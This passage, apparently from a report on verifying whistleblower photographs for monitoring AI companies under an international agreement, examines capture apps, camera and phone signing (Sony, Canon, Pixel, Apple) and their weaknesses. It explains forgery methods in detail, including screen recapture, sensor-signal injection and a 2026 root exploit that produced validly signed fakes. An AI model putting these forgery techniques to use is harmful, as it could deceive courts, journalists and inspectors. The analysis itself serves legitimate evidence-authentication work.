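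eyeWitness answers the second question by taking custody. The footage stays in an encrypted gallery inside the app until the witness decides to upload it to a database that the legal publisher LexisNexis hosts. The system then logs who opens the file and when. Witnesses may share their footage with anyone they like, but only after a copy has gone to eyeWitness, as MediaShift (2016) reported.

Custody can still help authenticate a recording after a camera's signing keys have been extracted, when a signature alone no longer can. Even after ElcomSoft extracted Canon's keys, an archive that had received a picture years earlier could still have testified that the picture existed by then and had not changed since. But custody starts only with the upload, so if the witness waits a week, the custodian doesn't know what happened to the file during that week.

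The custodian also reviews the material. The IBA says in *IBA-founded eyeWitness to Atrocities marks ten years of capturing evidence* that people had captured more than 85,000 recordings with the app by 2025, and that reviewers had spent more than 55,000 hours on visual evidence, or roughly 40 minutes per recording. This work produced 104 legal dossiers. eyeWitness has five staff in London, so it depends on lawyers from large firms who work for free.

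All of this requires trust in eyeWitness and LexisNexis. Starling Lab tries to reduce the need for trust by registering hashes on public ledgers, where no single organisation can quietly change them. It keeps encrypted copies of the files in a commercial data centre and on two decentralised storage networks. Anyone who later receives a picture can compare its hash with the public record without relying on Starling. Someone still has to keep the picture itself and explain what it shows.

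### The trial of two militia commanders in 2018

A military court in the Democratic Republic of Congo was the first court to admit pictures taken with the eyeWitness app, according to Just Security's *Incorporating Digital Technology in the Investigation of International Crimes*. The court was trying two commanders of the FDLR, a rebel militia that had attacked the villages of Lumenje and Kamananga in May 2012. TRIAL International's *Kamananga and Lumenje* (2019) puts the death toll at 48. On 21 September 2018 the court convicted both men of murder and torture as crimes against humanity and sentenced them to life in prison.

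According to WITNESS's *Use of Video Evidence leads to Justice in Democratic Republic of Congo*, one of the lawyers on the case filmed mass graves in the villages in July 2017, five years after the killings, and the court saw an extract of the video. WITNESS had trained the lawyers to film and preserve evidence, and eyeWitness supplied the secure transmission and storage. The app's data could help establish where and when the lawyer had filmed, and that nobody had edited the video since. Other evidence must have connected the commanders to the crimes, because the app's data could not establish who had killed the people in the graves or who had given the orders.

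Debevoise & Plimpton's *Pro Bono Project Leads to Crimes Against Humanity Ruling in the DRC* (2018) calls the footage central to the convictions. The law firm's lawyers work on eyeWitness dossiers, and the claim seems too strong for video of five-year-old graves. In JusticeInfo's *New technology used in Congolese trial for first time*, a representative of TRIAL International, which supported the victims, makes the more modest claim that pictures are sometimes the only way for judges to see a crime scene far from the court.

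TRIAL International and WITNESS had also trained judges and lawyers to recognise authentic digital images, according to SciDev.Net's *Digital evidence opens doors to human rights probes*. A court that had never handled this kind of evidence probably needed some such training. But in a dispute with an AI company, someone with no stake in the case would have to train the inspectors, or the company could reasonably object.

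eyeWitness footage has since been used in more mundane cases in Ukraine. It supported three claims for compensation for damaged commercial property in Kharkiv. In a fourth case, a company challenged a tax decision, arguing that the bombing of its office had destroyed its financial records and delayed its filing. In all four cases, the footage was evidence of visible damage, which is much easier to photograph than criminal responsibility.

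### The schools in Kharkiv

Starling Lab's best-documented case used ProofMode. Simon's *New Evidence Techniques Document Bombed Ukrainian Schools For ICC* describes it step by step. The investigation began with public posts on the messaging service Telegram from 2 to 16 March 2022, as Russian forces approached Kharkiv. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a think tank, found 144 posts that showed artillery fire and that they could locate, partly from satellite images. Lawyers at Hala Systems, Starling's partner, then selected attacks on schools, which international law protects unless they have become military objectives.

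The posts did not show the damage closely enough, so the team hired local people to photograph two schools with ProofMode. The photographers sent the files to Starling through Signal, an encrypted messenger, after the two sides had established trust between their phone numbers. The pictures showed details such as shrapnel marks and damage from what appeared to be an air-dropped bomb. The team placed the pictures on an interactive map that showed the camera's position and direction for each one.

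The photographs were evidence of what had hit the schools, but photographs of the damage, even signed ones, could not settle whether the attacks were crimes. A pro-Russian Telegram group claimed that soldiers of Ukraine's Azov Battalion had occupied one of the schools, which could have made it a legitimate target. The legal team archived this claim and argued against it in the submission.

Starling and Hala sent two submissions to the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, in June 2022 and January 2023. The prosecutor can accept information in almost any form at this stage, so the submissions do not show that a judge would admit the photographs. Simon acknowledges that the court's permissive rules do not strictly require the extra cryptographic proof, but argues that it will matter more as generated images improve. The prosecutor's staff were unfamiliar with the techniques, so the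 team also supplied spreadsheets of the hashes and timestamps.

Starling later built ProofMode into a modified version of Signal. According to Starling Lab's *ProofMode Authentication*, the app registers each picture's hash through OpenTimestamps, a service that uses the Bitcoin ledger to prove that data existed by a certain time. The app also puts the first 16 digits of the hash into the memo of a tiny payment to the recipient. If the digits are hexadecimal, they contain 64 bits, so someone who intercepted a picture would need about $2^{64}$ attempts to find an altered version that matched. A dishonest sender could prepare two pictures with the same 16 digits in about $2^{32}$ attempts, which an ordinary computer can manage, but the full hash on the Bitcoin ledger would distinguish them.

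Local photographers used this app to regularly photograph schools in Kharkiv. Starling says the pictures verified that the schools were not in military use. Regular pictures make a false accusation of military use harder to sustain, but they can't rule out soldiers who were there between pictures or outside the frame.

### Protecting the witness

eyeWitness lets people register under a nickname and disguise the app as a calculator or an ordinary camera. Anyone who seizes the phone and enters the wrong PIN sees the phone's normal photo gallery. After uploading, the witness can delete the footage, or quickly remove the whole app with its contents. MediaShift described the aim as letting the app act as the witness so that the source could remain anonymous.

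In Kharkiv, Starling wanted its photographs to be attributable to the people who took them, even if those people could not testify later. A photographer could hand over the phone to show that it contained the key that had signed the pictures. But if the wrong people seized a witness's phone, the same key could incriminate the witness.

Uploading a recording can also identify the witness. Some apps record the internet address from which a witness sends the file, and the authorities can compel an internet provider to name the customer using that address. A check by the mobile network, as in Starling's 5G prototype, would give the operator a record connecting a SIM card to the evidence. None of these apps can protect someone who is seen filming, as the head of CyberLab, which analysed eyeWitness's security, warns in the dev.ua article.

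### What would carry over to an AI company

An agreement's monitoring body could copy eyeWitness's custody arrangements fairly easily. It could provide an app that uploads directly to its own archive, log every access, and know the employee's name without revealing it to the company. It could also accept evidence as informally as the International Criminal Court's prosecutor does, and wait to judge what the evidence proves until investigators have looked for corroboration.

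Recordings of a training run would be harder to corroborate. Graves and bomb damage were still there when the lawyer and the photographers arrived, and researchers could compare the Kharkiv posts with satellite images. A training run leaves much less for an outsider to see, and the company controls both the building and most of the records. Investigators might therefore have to rely more on a photograph of a monitor than they did on the video of the graves, although the photograph is much harder to interpret.

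The witnesses in these cases could generally use their own phones, in places where having a phone was not an offence. An employee in a secured facility may have neither advantage. If the employer manages the phone, it may be able to see which apps are installed, so disguising the app as a calculator would offer little protection. Location data is also more dangerous indoors, where GPS works poorly and the nearby Wi-Fi networks probably belong to the company. If the data is precise enough to prove that someone took the picture in a particular control room at 3 a.m., the company can check who was on shift.

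Some employees will therefore be unable to use a capture app, or will sensibly decide not to. WITNESS's *Ticks or it didn't happen* (2019) raised this problem about people with old phones or poor internet and GPS reception, and quoted the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci's argument that verification should be a choice. A monitoring body that accepted only signed recordings would exclude such people, possibly including those under the tightest surveillance. It would do better to treat a signature as one of several forms of support, and to investigate unsigned recordings too.

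## Sony and Canon newsroom cameras and the problem of photographing a screen

Capture apps depend on a phone's operating system to give them a genuine picture. Sony, Canon and Leica sell cameras that avoid this weakness by signing pictures themselves, but a forger can still photograph a generated image on a good display, a technique called recapture. Every cryptographic check then passes, because the camera did take the picture. Better key storage would not help, because the forger does not need to steal a key. TV Technology's *The AI Dilemma* points out that C2PA cannot prove that nothing happened before the first signature, and in a recapture the fake image already exists by then.

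### Traces of a photographed screen

The best-known trace of recapture is moiré, a pattern of stripes or waves that appears when the display's grid of pixels and the sensor's grid don't line up. Suppose the lens projects each display pixel onto 1.1 sensor pixels. The display's grid then repeats about 0.909 times per sensor pixel, which is too fine for the sensor to record correctly. It appears instead as a coarser pattern with a frequency of

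$$1 - \frac{1}{1.1} \approx 0.091$$

cycles per pixel, or one stripe every 11 pixels. A forger can weaken the stripes by moving the camera or focusing slightly off the screen, although the second method also softens the picture.

Edges in a photo of a screen also tend to blur, because the display has limited resolution and the lens adds some blur. The screen may be brighter in the middle than at the sides, or its glass may reflect the room. Focus data can also reveal the forgery. If the camera focused at 60 cm and the picture shows a street, the street was almost certainly on a screen or a print.

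*Mitigating S-RAHA* (2026) tested a small neural network that looks for moiré, degraded edges and uneven lighting. S-RAHA stands for "screen recaptured analog hole attack", in which someone photographs a screen to get round an app's block on screenshots. The network classified 98.89% of the test pictures correctly, across several devices and settings. ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, scored 4.67 percentage points lower.

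Even with an error rate of about 1.1%, most of the network's alarms can be false if recaptures are rare. Suppose the rate is the same for genuine and recaptured pictures, and an archive receives 10,000 genuine pictures and 10 recaptures. The network would flag about 110 of the genuine pictures and probably all 10 recaptures, so only about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

A monitoring body that receives a few photographs has more reason to worry about a determined forger, who can try different displays and distances until a picture passes. *Mitigating S-RAHA* leaves tests against deliberate evasion to future work. It also lists high-quality recaptures from modern OLED displays as a remaining weakness, and a careful forger would presumably use one of these displays.

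### Sony's depth check

Sony's camera measures depth when it takes the picture, so Sony doesn't have to rely on traces in the finished image. According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* page for news organisations, the camera embeds this depth information in the file with the signature and keeps the signing keys in its chipset.

The depth information comes from the autofocus system, according to Digital Camera World. Sony's cameras focus mainly by phase detection, in which pairs of sensor pixels receive light through opposite sides of the lens. An object at the focus distance appears in the same place in both views, while a nearer or more distant object appears shifted. The shift is proportional to the diameter of the object's blur spot on the sensor, which for a simple lens is

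$$c = \frac{f^2}{N} \cdot \frac{|D - F|}{D\,(F - f)}$$

where $f$ is the focal length, $N$ the f-number, $F$ the focus distance and $D$ the distance to the object.

With a 50 mm lens at f/2.8 focused on a person 2 m away, each point on a wall 3 m away blurs into a spot about 0.15 mm wide, or about 30 sensor pixels if each pixel is 0.005 mm wide. If the camera faces a screen 2 m away that fills the frame, every point on the screen is at the focus distance and the shift is zero everywhere. Tilting the screen produces a shift that changes at a constant rate across the picture, so software can still recognise a flat surface.

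The method works less well at long range. With the same lens focused at 50 m, a building 100 m away has a blur spot of only 0.009 mm, or less than two pixels. A real but distant scene may therefore look nearly as flat as a screen. Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* reports that the system may be unable to reach a verdict in some conditions, and this is probably one reason why.

Sony emphasises that the picture and the depth information reach the sensor along a single light axis. With a separate depth sensor, a forger could point the lens at a screen and the depth sensor at a real room.

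Sony claims "a high degree of accuracy" for the check but gives no error rate on its product page. An inspectorate would need to know how often flat images pass, how often real scenes fail or produce no verdict, and what happens when someone tries to fool the camera. Film studios already place actors in front of large LED walls that display the background, and a forger could do the same with a few pieces of real furniture. The depth information might reveal that a supposedly distant background was only 5 m away, but a check that looked for any depth at all could pass the scene. A monitoring body should commission tests of this kind before relying on Sony's verdicts.

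### Who can use Sony's system

Until December 2026 Sony offered the system to news organisations and the photojournalists who worked with them. It then opened part of it to individuals:

| | News organisations | Individual photographers |
|---|---|---|
| Available since | 2023, starting with field trials | 2 December 2026 |
| Stills | JPEG and RAW | JPEG and RAW |
| Video | MP4, with some limits | Not covered |
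| Cameras | Ten models, plus the PXW-Z300 for video | The same ten models |
| Who runs the check | The newsroom, on Sony's paid Image Validation Site | The photographer, who can share the result as a web report |

Sony's authenticity service supports eight Alpha cameras and two cinema cameras, the FX3 and FX30. Individuals must register and buy a signature licence for $24.99 a year. Reports cost extra beyond a small free allowance. The service cannot check pictures from other makers' cameras or pictures already posted on a social network, according to Digitec's *Sony launches authenticity proof for photos*.

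The report, which Sony calls Camera Verify, shows that a compatible camera took the picture, summarises the edits and identifies who issued the report. It can also show the capture time and the result of the depth check. Nick Didlick, who photographed the 2026 Winter Olympics, calls the report a "birth certificate" in PetaPixel's *This Is How an Olympics Photographer Proves the Authenticity of His Photos*. His reports include a small preview of each unedited picture, so an editor can compare the published version with what the camera recorded.

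Pageau (2026), in *Sony Electronics Expands Its Camera Authenticity Solution to Photographers*, quotes Sony executive Yang Cheng, who argues that a newsroom can vouch for its photographers but most photographers have no institution behind them. An employee who leaks a photograph also lacks that backing, but can hardly publish a report that names its issuer. Registering for the licence also creates a record linking the employee to the camera.

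It would be safer for the monitoring body to run the check itself, but then it would depend on Sony. The depth check and the analysis of edits work only for subscribers to Sony's verification service. Sony also supplies software that a newsroom can run on its own computers, but describes it as checking whether a file contains a camera signature. The monitoring body would therefore have to send a secret photograph to Sony, or negotiate a private arrangement, to get a depth verdict on it.

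Sony gives photographers a free default certificate, but warns that this certificate does not guarantee a valid C2PA signature and recommends using one equivalent to a certificate on a trust list. A picture signed with the default certificate might pass every test on Sony's own site, yet an ordinary validator would not recognise the signer. Anyone preparing cameras for witnesses should replace the default certificate first.

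Sony attaches a capture time from its server, which the photographer cannot change. A camera without a connection presumably cannot get a fresh server time, so the feature would be of little use in a building that blocks radio signals. Photographers can add a trusted timestamp on a computer afterwards, but it shows only that the picture existed by then.

### When the real subject is a monitor

An employee's honest photograph of a control-room monitor can have all the traces of a recapture, because its subject is a screen. Sony's page for news organisations does not discuss this case, but it lists "not photo of photo, not video of video" among the things that the validation site confirms. This suggests that a close-up of a monitor would fail the depth check or produce no verdict. A failure would not be evidence against the employee, who never claimed to have photographed anything but a screen.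 The company could still quote it to people who did not know what the check measures.

The employee could step back until the picture included the desk, the keyboard and the wall behind the monitor. The depth check would then probably find a three-dimensional scene, but it would be measuring the room, and the company disputes the text on the screen. Somebody could have opened a false control panel in a web browser and enlarged it to fill the monitor, and the camera would record the same light as it would from a real one.

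But stepping back makes one kind of forgery harder. If a forger generates a picture of the whole control room and photographs it on a display, the room and the monitor lie in a single plane. In a genuine photograph, the depth information should show the monitor as a flat rectangle with the keyboard in front of it and the wall behind. Any moiré should stop at the edge of the monitor. Sony illustrates its validation site with a depth map next to the photograph, and an inspector could learn more from that map than from a pass or fail result. A recapture detector that gives one result for the whole picture would be a poor tool here.

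### Canon's system and Leica's cameras

Canon added C2PA signing to the EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II in 2025, at first only for registered news agencies, according to Canon's *EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II* (2025). In May 2026, Canon launched the Authenticity Imaging System, a paid service for these two cameras, in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. The service issues the cameras' certificates, applies trusted timestamps and lets a newsroom check a picture's history up to publication. RedShark News reported at launch that there was no date for North America.

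Reuters helped with the technical preparations and tested both cameras before the launch. According to Canon (2026), Reuters found that they could reliably generate authenticated provenance data. A news agency cannot use a camera that sometimes fails to sign its pictures. But the result concerns genuine pictures, and Canon does not report that Reuters tried to get a false one signed. Canon's old system, which ElcomSoft broke, would also have passed such a test.

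Canon's announcement does not mention a depth check. Canon's cameras also focus by phase detection, so Canon could probably add one. Without one, anyone who receives a signed Canon picture has to check the image itself for signs that the camera photographed a screen.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* identifies Leica's M11-P as the first consumer camera with built-in credentials. The M11-P is a manual-focus camera, so it has no autofocus data for making a depth map. Leica now builds signing into several cameras, according to Stout, while Fujifilm and Panasonic have endorsed the C2PA standard but haven't released a product that uses it.

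### Signing video and sound

In October 2025 Sony became the first camera company to verify the authenticity of video, according to PetaPixel's *Sony Is the First Camera Company to Verify Authenticity of Video Content* (2025). Sony reports that it worked on the technology with the BBC's research department. The system signs MP4 files at up to 222 megabits per second, but not 8K, slow-motion or sped-up recordings. All ten still cameras can sign video with the right licence, as can the PXW-Z300, a professional camcorder. The camcorder does not support the depth check, so its signed video has no special protection against recapture. Individual photographers cannot yet use Sony's video service. On phones, ProofMode also covers video.

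Video can make recapture harder to hide, though it doesn't make forgery impossible. When a camera moves through a real room, nearby objects shift against the background, whereas on a flat screen everything moves together. A witness could also film a monitor while scrolling through records or opening files, so a forger would have to build a working imitation instead of a single image.

A camera can sign a finished video much as it signs a photograph, by hashing the whole file once the recording stops. But a journalist or investigator often needs only thirty seconds from an hour of footage, and cutting the file changes its hash. Sony lets news organisations trim long videos while keeping the signature.

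A camera can use a Merkle tree to sign a recording once and still let a validator check any segment separately. The camera divides the recording into short segments and hashes each one. It then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. It signs only the root. To check a segment, a validator recomputes the root from that segment and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. An hour of video has 1,800 two-second segments, so checking one takes at most 11 neighbouring hashes, or 352 bytes with SHA-256.

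The trimmed clip can then carry proof that it came from the signed recording. But the proof does not show what happened in the rest of the hour, so whoever trimmed the clip could have removed an innocent explanation. A monitoring body should ask for the full recording and do any trimming itself.

Viewers of a live stream need to check the video while it is still arriving, so the camera has to sign segments as it goes, singly or in small groups, instead of waiting for the root. It should number the segments and link them in a hash chain so that nobody can reorder the stream or remove a piece from the middle unnoticed. If a guard seized a witness's camera after forty minutes, viewers could still verify everything that had already arrived. But they could not tell whether someone had seized the camera or deleted the last twenty minutes of the stream, unless the camera also signed a closing record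 at the end of every complete recording.

Broadcasters must also carry these signatures through their equipment. Thomas Bause Mason, of the Society of Motion Picture and Television Engineers, told TV Technology that professional media systems are not yet ready to support provenance from end to end. A witness who sends a stream straight to a monitoring body would avoid most of that equipment.

If the hash covers the whole MP4 file, it also protects the soundtrack against later changes. But the depth check tests only the picture. A forger could film real people in a real meeting room, facing away from the camera, while a hidden loudspeaker played a cloned voice. The camera would sign the recording, and the depth map would correctly show a three-dimensional room.

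## Google's Pixel 10 and one-time signing keys

An employee of an AI company is much more likely to carry a phone than a Sony camera with a signature licence. In *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited*, Google executives Richardson and Kohli (2026) describe the Pixel 10, released in August 2025, as the first smartphone to sign pictures in its built-in camera app. The owner doesn't have to register, buy a licence or install anything, and can't turn signing off, as the software developer Bray (2025) notes in a slide presentation. This is an advantage for a witness whose phone is seized, because every Pixel has the standard camera app, while a disguised copy of eyeWitness would look suspicious if anyone recognised it.

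### From the security chip to the certificate

Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, explain Google's design. The phone's secure element is a chip called the Titan M2, and Google runs the certificate authority. In outline, a signed photograph involves these steps:

1. As the phone starts, each stage of its software measures the next one before handing over control.
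2. The Pixel Camera app asks the Titan M2 for a new key pair. The chip generates it and keeps the private key.
3. Android Key Attestation produces a signed statement about the phone, the app and the new key.
4. Google's certificate authority checks the statement and issues a certificate for the public key.
5. The owner takes a picture, the app builds the manifest, and the Titan M2 signs it.
6. The phone adds a timestamp and never signs another picture with that key.

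The measurements in step 1 follow a scheme called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine). If one stage holds a secret $s_n$ and the code of the next stage is $c_{n+1}$, the phone computes the next stage's secret roughly as

$$s_{n+1} = \mathrm{KDF}(s_n, H(c_{n+1}))$$

where $H$ is a hash function and KDF is a function that derives a new secret from its inputs. If somebody has altered the code of any stage, that stage and all later ones get different secrets, so the phone cannot pass itself off as one with the original code.

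The certificate authority learns from the attestation in step 3 that the private key is in the Titan M2, that the phone started a certified version of Android, and how recent the phone's security patches are. It also learns which app asked for the key and which developer signed that app. A home-made camera app could get a key from the chip, but Google should therefore refuse to certify that key.

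The Titan M2 has passed an evaluation at AVA_VAN.5, the most demanding level of vulnerability testing under Common Criteria. ElcomSoft's method of copying keys from a camera's ordinary memory would fail against such a chip. Rita El Khoury of Android Authority made basic attempts to pass off an AI-edited picture as a direct capture from a Pixel 10, and all of them failed.

### Why each key signs only one picture

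A signed file includes the signer's public key, so anyone can check whether two files have the same key. If a phone always used one key, an employer who found a signed holiday photograph on an employee's public profile could compare its key with the one in a leaked photograph. A match would show that the same phone took both.

Google prevents this by giving every picture its own key and certificate. In the notation of the first section, one picture has the public key $Q_1 = d_1G$ and the next has $Q_2 = d_2G$. The Titan M2 chose $d_1$ and $d_2$ independently, so knowing $Q_1$ doesn't help anyone recognise $Q_2$. According to Bray, the manifest identifies the device only as "Pixel camera", so it doesn't reveal which phone took the picture either.

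Google's certificate authority doesn't need a user account because it authenticates the phone and the app, not the person. Some C2PA products collect more personal information. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells a scenario by WITNESS about a documentary filmmaker who wants to send footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously. Her editing software supports C2PA, and she gave it her name, email address and country when she installed it.

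The same design makes an investigator's job harder. If a monitoring body receives ten photographs of a control room over three months, all with valid Pixel signatures, it can't tell from the certificates whether they came from one employee or ten. One forger could pose as several witnesses who seem to corroborate each other, or add a false picture to a genuine series.

One-time keys also rule out a form of proof that Starling Lab wanted in Kharkiv, where a photographer could hand over a phone to show that it contained the key used to sign the pictures. If a Pixel deletes each key after use, neither its owner nor an employer who seizes the phone can prove authorship this way.

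A witness who wants to link pictures can still do so by creating a separate key pair, signing each file with it, and giving the public key only to the monitoring body. The body would then know that the same person had sent all ten photographs, but the company would still learn nothing from the certificates inside the files. This seems better than a phone that links every picture by default, because the witness can decide who learns of the connection.

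### What Google could learn when it issues a certificate

Lynch and Hanna write that neither Google nor anyone else could use Content Credentials to link a user's images. The mathematics supports this for outsiders who have only the pictures, but for Google itself the claim depends on a promise about what its servers record.

The certificate authority must receive each public key to certify it. Each request shows the phone's network address and the time, and includes an attestation describing the phone's software and patches. If Google kept all this, it could take the public key from a leaked photograph, look up the request, and find the address. If the phone had been on a company's Wi-Fi, the address would point to that company's building. Google says its certificate authorities have a strict policy against logging information, such as IP addresses, that could tie a certificate to a user.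 Outsiders cannot check that from a signed photograph, and a government might be able to order Google to change the policy.

The phone can sign pictures without a connection, so it presumably gets a supply of certificates in advance. This would help the witness, because the time of the request would not reveal when they took the picture. But a server that issued twenty certificates in a single session could record that they all went to the same phone.

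Another Google service certifies the phone's attestation keys, under a system called Remote Key Provisioning. That service presumably has to recognise individual phones to reject fake ones, so a witness has to trust Google not to combine the two services' records.

One-time certificates also make revocation checks less private. Each check reveals to the online service which certificate somebody is examining, and because each Pixel certificate belongs to only one picture, it would also reveal which picture.

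### Timestamps made without a connection

The Pixel 10 can make its own trusted timestamps, while most signing devices need a connection to get one. Its main processor, the Tensor G5, keeps a clock in a secure environment, separate from the Android clock that the owner can set. The phone synchronises the secure clock regularly while it is online. When the owner takes a picture, the phone signs a timestamp from the secure clock, so the picture can remain valid after its certificate expires, even if the phone was offline when it took the picture.

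The clock should be accurate enough for almost any dispute. An ordinary quartz oscillator drifts by about 20 parts per million, or

$$86{,}400 \times 0.00002 \approx 1.7$$

seconds in a day. An employee could spend a long shift in a building that blocks radio signals and still get a time that was right to within a couple of seconds.

The secure clock runs only while the phone is on. If a company made employees switch off their phones at the entrance and someone turned one back on inside, the phone would presumably have no trusted time until it could connect again. A flat battery would have the same effect.

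The checking software also has to recognise Google's timestamps. Bray's slides from 2025 show a Pixel 10 timestamp that a checking tool marked as "untrusted", probably because the tool did not yet have the right root certificate. A monitoring body could add that certificate to its own checking software, but a newspaper using another tool might still see a warning.

An outside time-stamping authority also confirms the time independently, whereas on the Pixel the same device certifies both the picture and the time. In *How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, the security researcher Buchanan (2026) is highly sceptical of Google's approach for this reason, although he has not tested it. As soon as employees have a signal again, they should send the monitoring body a hash of the picture, so that it can confirm that the picture existed by then.

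### What Assurance Level 2 leaves open

Pixel Camera has a Level 2 rating. Lynch and Hanna wrote in September 2025 that only Android made this level possible for a mobile app. The rating gives a recipient good reason to think that the private key is in protected hardware and that Google checked the app and the operating system before certifying the key. It is much weaker evidence of how the picture reached the app.

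Google's list of checks does not include the image sensor, so the rating does not rule out false data injected between the sensor and the processor. The design in *Signing Right Away* would add statements to the manifest so that a validator could see evidence that the sensor was authenticated and its path to the processor was protected. Google says it is helping C2PA define future levels with protections deeper in the hardware. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) argues that, for signing devices in general, a secure system has to account for what goes into the secure part of the device.

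The phone also processes the picture heavily before signing it. The IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, says a modern phone usually merges several images taken at different exposures. The IPTC introduced the term "computational capture" for this in September 2024, and the Pixel 10 puts that label on its ordinary photographs. Pictures edited with the phone's AI tools get a different label. According to Google's help page, however, Google Photos describes a default Pixel 10 photograph more simply as "Media captured with a camera".

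Merging exposures makes little difference to a photograph of a building, but it could distort a photograph of a monitor, because the numbers on the screen may change between exposures. If a counter went from 1,999 to 2,000 during capture, the merged picture might contain a blurred or misleading number that was never on the screen. The signature would still correctly show that Pixel Camera had produced the picture. An employee who wants to document a number should take several photographs, or a video, and avoid any mode that uses generative AI to fill in detail.

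The signature also depends on an uncompromised operating system, and this protection has already failed in practice.

### The attack of August 2026

*C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026), published on 25 August 2026, includes an AI-generated picture with a valid Pixel Camera signature. Readers could open it in the Content Authenticity Initiative's online tool and see it described as a camera photograph. Buchanan also posted a video to YouTube that no camera had recorded, and YouTube labelled it as captured with a camera.

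The attack requires root access, or complete control over Android. People usually get it by unlocking the phone's startup software and installing a modified system. Attestation reveals this, and Google then refuses to issue certificates. But an attacker can also exploit a flaw in Android while the phone is running. This leaves the startup software locked and the patch date unchanged, so the phone still passes attestation and Google's servers certify its keys.

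With root access, Buchanan could make the Titan M2 chip sign anything he chose as if it came from Pixel Camera, without extracting any keys. Horshack did something similar to the Nikon Z6 III using a menu function, whereas Buchanan had to break into the operating system.

However, breaking in was not very hard. Buchanan first did it by physically disturbing the phone's hardware with cheap equipment. By the time he published, other people had released software that gave root access on even fully patched Pixels. Google can fix software flaws like these, but an attacker may know of others that Google doesn't. Buchanan points out that governments and phone-forensics companies stockpile undisclosed exploits. Governments are also among the parties most likely to want a convincing forgery in a dispute over an international agreement.

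He concludes that C2PA on Android is broken in a way that nobody can realistically patch. That is a little too broad, since by his own account a security update stopped his hardware attack on a cheap Samsung phone. The evidence for Pixels is strong, because anyone could check the forged picture. *Media Integrity and Authentication* had argued six months earlier that secure signing was relatively tractable on phones, partly because Android and iOS can detect when somebody has rooted a device. The forgery weakens that argument, since they evidently can't always detect it.

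Google appears to have removed the YouTube label within hours, and Buchanan replaced the video with another forgery. He says he reported the problems to the relevant parties at least 90 days before publishing. Google does not appear to have published a fuller response.

One-time certificates would make it difficult to invalidate all the forgeries signed by a phone. Google could revoke the certificate of a known forgery, but to find other pictures from the same phone it would need records that it promises not to keep. It could instead revoke every certificate from a certain period, as Nikon did, but that would invalidate a very large number of genuine photographs.

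A trusted timestamp from an outside authority can limit the damage. If it shows that a signed picture existed in January 2026, a forger could not have used the exploits that became public that summer, and would have needed a private exploit or a hardware attack. But C2PA allows parts of a file to lie outside the hash, and the timestamp proves nothing about those parts. In his October article, Buchanan used this rule to present a signed picture of winning lottery numbers with a timestamp from hours before the draw, without attacking the time-stamping authority. A monitoring body should therefore reject, or at least examine by hand, any file in which the validator reports additional exclusions.

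### Which Android phones sign ordinary photographs

Google announced in May 2026 that it would extend signing to video on the Pixel 8, 9 and 10 within weeks. Buchanan tested the published exploit on a Pixel 8a and a Pixel 9a and recommends it for reproducing his results, so these older phones can apparently get certificates for still pictures too. If a photograph's manifest lists only "Pixel camera", an examiner can't tell from it whether the phone was a new model or an old one with more known flaws.

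The Pixel 11 followed in August 2026 with a new processor, the Tensor G6. Google's camera app presumably still signs what it records, though PetaPixel's *Google Pixel 11 Pro* (2026) doesn't highlight this feature. A new mode, Magic Capture, picks still photographs out of a video after it has been recorded. If Pixel Camera signs these stills as camera captures, Google has to make sure nobody can substitute another video first. Nikon overlooked a similar substitution in its multiple-exposure function.

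In early 2025, Samsung's Galaxy S25 added Content Credentials to pictures that the owner had edited with AI, but not to ordinary photographs, according to PetaPixel's *Samsung’s Image Authenticity Approach is Backward and It’s AI’s Fault* (2025). PhoneArena's *Your AI-edited photos are about to expose themselves* reports that Samsung later extended the feature to older Galaxy phones. For the Galaxy S26, Creative Collaboration's *Samsung to auto-tag AI generated photos in Galaxy S26* (2026) again describes tags for AI-generated pictures. Neither Samsung nor any other large Android maker besides Google appears to have announced signing for ordinary photographs.

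Lynch and Hanna argue against labelling only AI pictures, citing research that people then wrongly assume unlabelled pictures are free of AI. Samsung's approach has a more direct drawback for a witness, because an employee who photographs a control-room monitor with a Galaxy S25 gets an unsigned file. If they then use the phone's AI editor to remove a reflection from the glass, Samsung adds a credential that marks the picture as containing AI-generated content.

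## Apple Reference Image and signing inside the sensor

Buchanan's forgeries worked because a Pixel signs a picture only after the operating system has handled it. In Apple Reference Image, the image sensor signs the picture before the operating system receives it. Apple (2026) announced the system with the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max on 9 September. It explained the design in a security paper (Apple, 2026) on 15 September, three weeks after Buchanan published his forgeries. The feature is optional and works only with the main camera of those two phones.

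A photographer who uses Apple Reference Image gets an ordinary photograph that they can edit and a reference image that nobody can change without invalidating Apple's signature. The Photos app can show both, so a viewer can see what the photographer edited.

Apple's paper sets three requirements. Semantic authenticity means that the reference image faithfully shows what the sensor captured, and that outsiders can check how the raw pixels became the finished picture. Resilience to compromise means that nobody can make a false reference image by tampering with the sensor, using common cryptographic attacks or taking over the phone's software, and that Apple can revoke any forgery that still gets through. Privacy preservation means that an outside observer can't tell whether two reference images came from the same phone, and that nobody, including Apple, sees the contents.

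Apple believes that no other commercial system meets all three. It criticises C2PA for attaching its records after capture, and the Pixel forgeries support this criticism. It also criticises C2PA for tying pictures to a device or a person, which is unfair to Google, whose one-time keys stop outsiders from linking a phone's pictures. Apple also writes that earlier systems took the time from the device's general operating system, but the Pixel 10 has a separate secure clock.

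### The key inside the sensor

In most phones and cameras, the sensor sends its data to the main processor over a connection with no encryption or authentication. *Signing Right Away* points out that shops openly sell adapters that convert a computer's HDMI video output into the signal a processor expects from a sensor. Without breaking into the operating system, an attacker could use one to play a generated video into a genuine phone, and a signing app would sign it.

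Apple's sensor signs the data before it reaches that connection. As Gregory explains, each sensor generates its own private key when the factory first starts it up, and never releases it. Apple certifies the matching public key. According to Engadget's *Here's how the iPhone 18 Pro's Apple Reference Image tech works*, Apple also records which sensor belongs to which phone. The phone's security processor, the Secure Enclave, also signs the picture with its own key, so Apple can later check that both signatures came from the same phone. If someone moved a genuine sensor into other equipment, the check would fail.

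Taking a reference photograph involves four steps:

1. The photographer selects Reference mode, and the sensor restarts in a special state that stops its built-in software from modifying the pixels.
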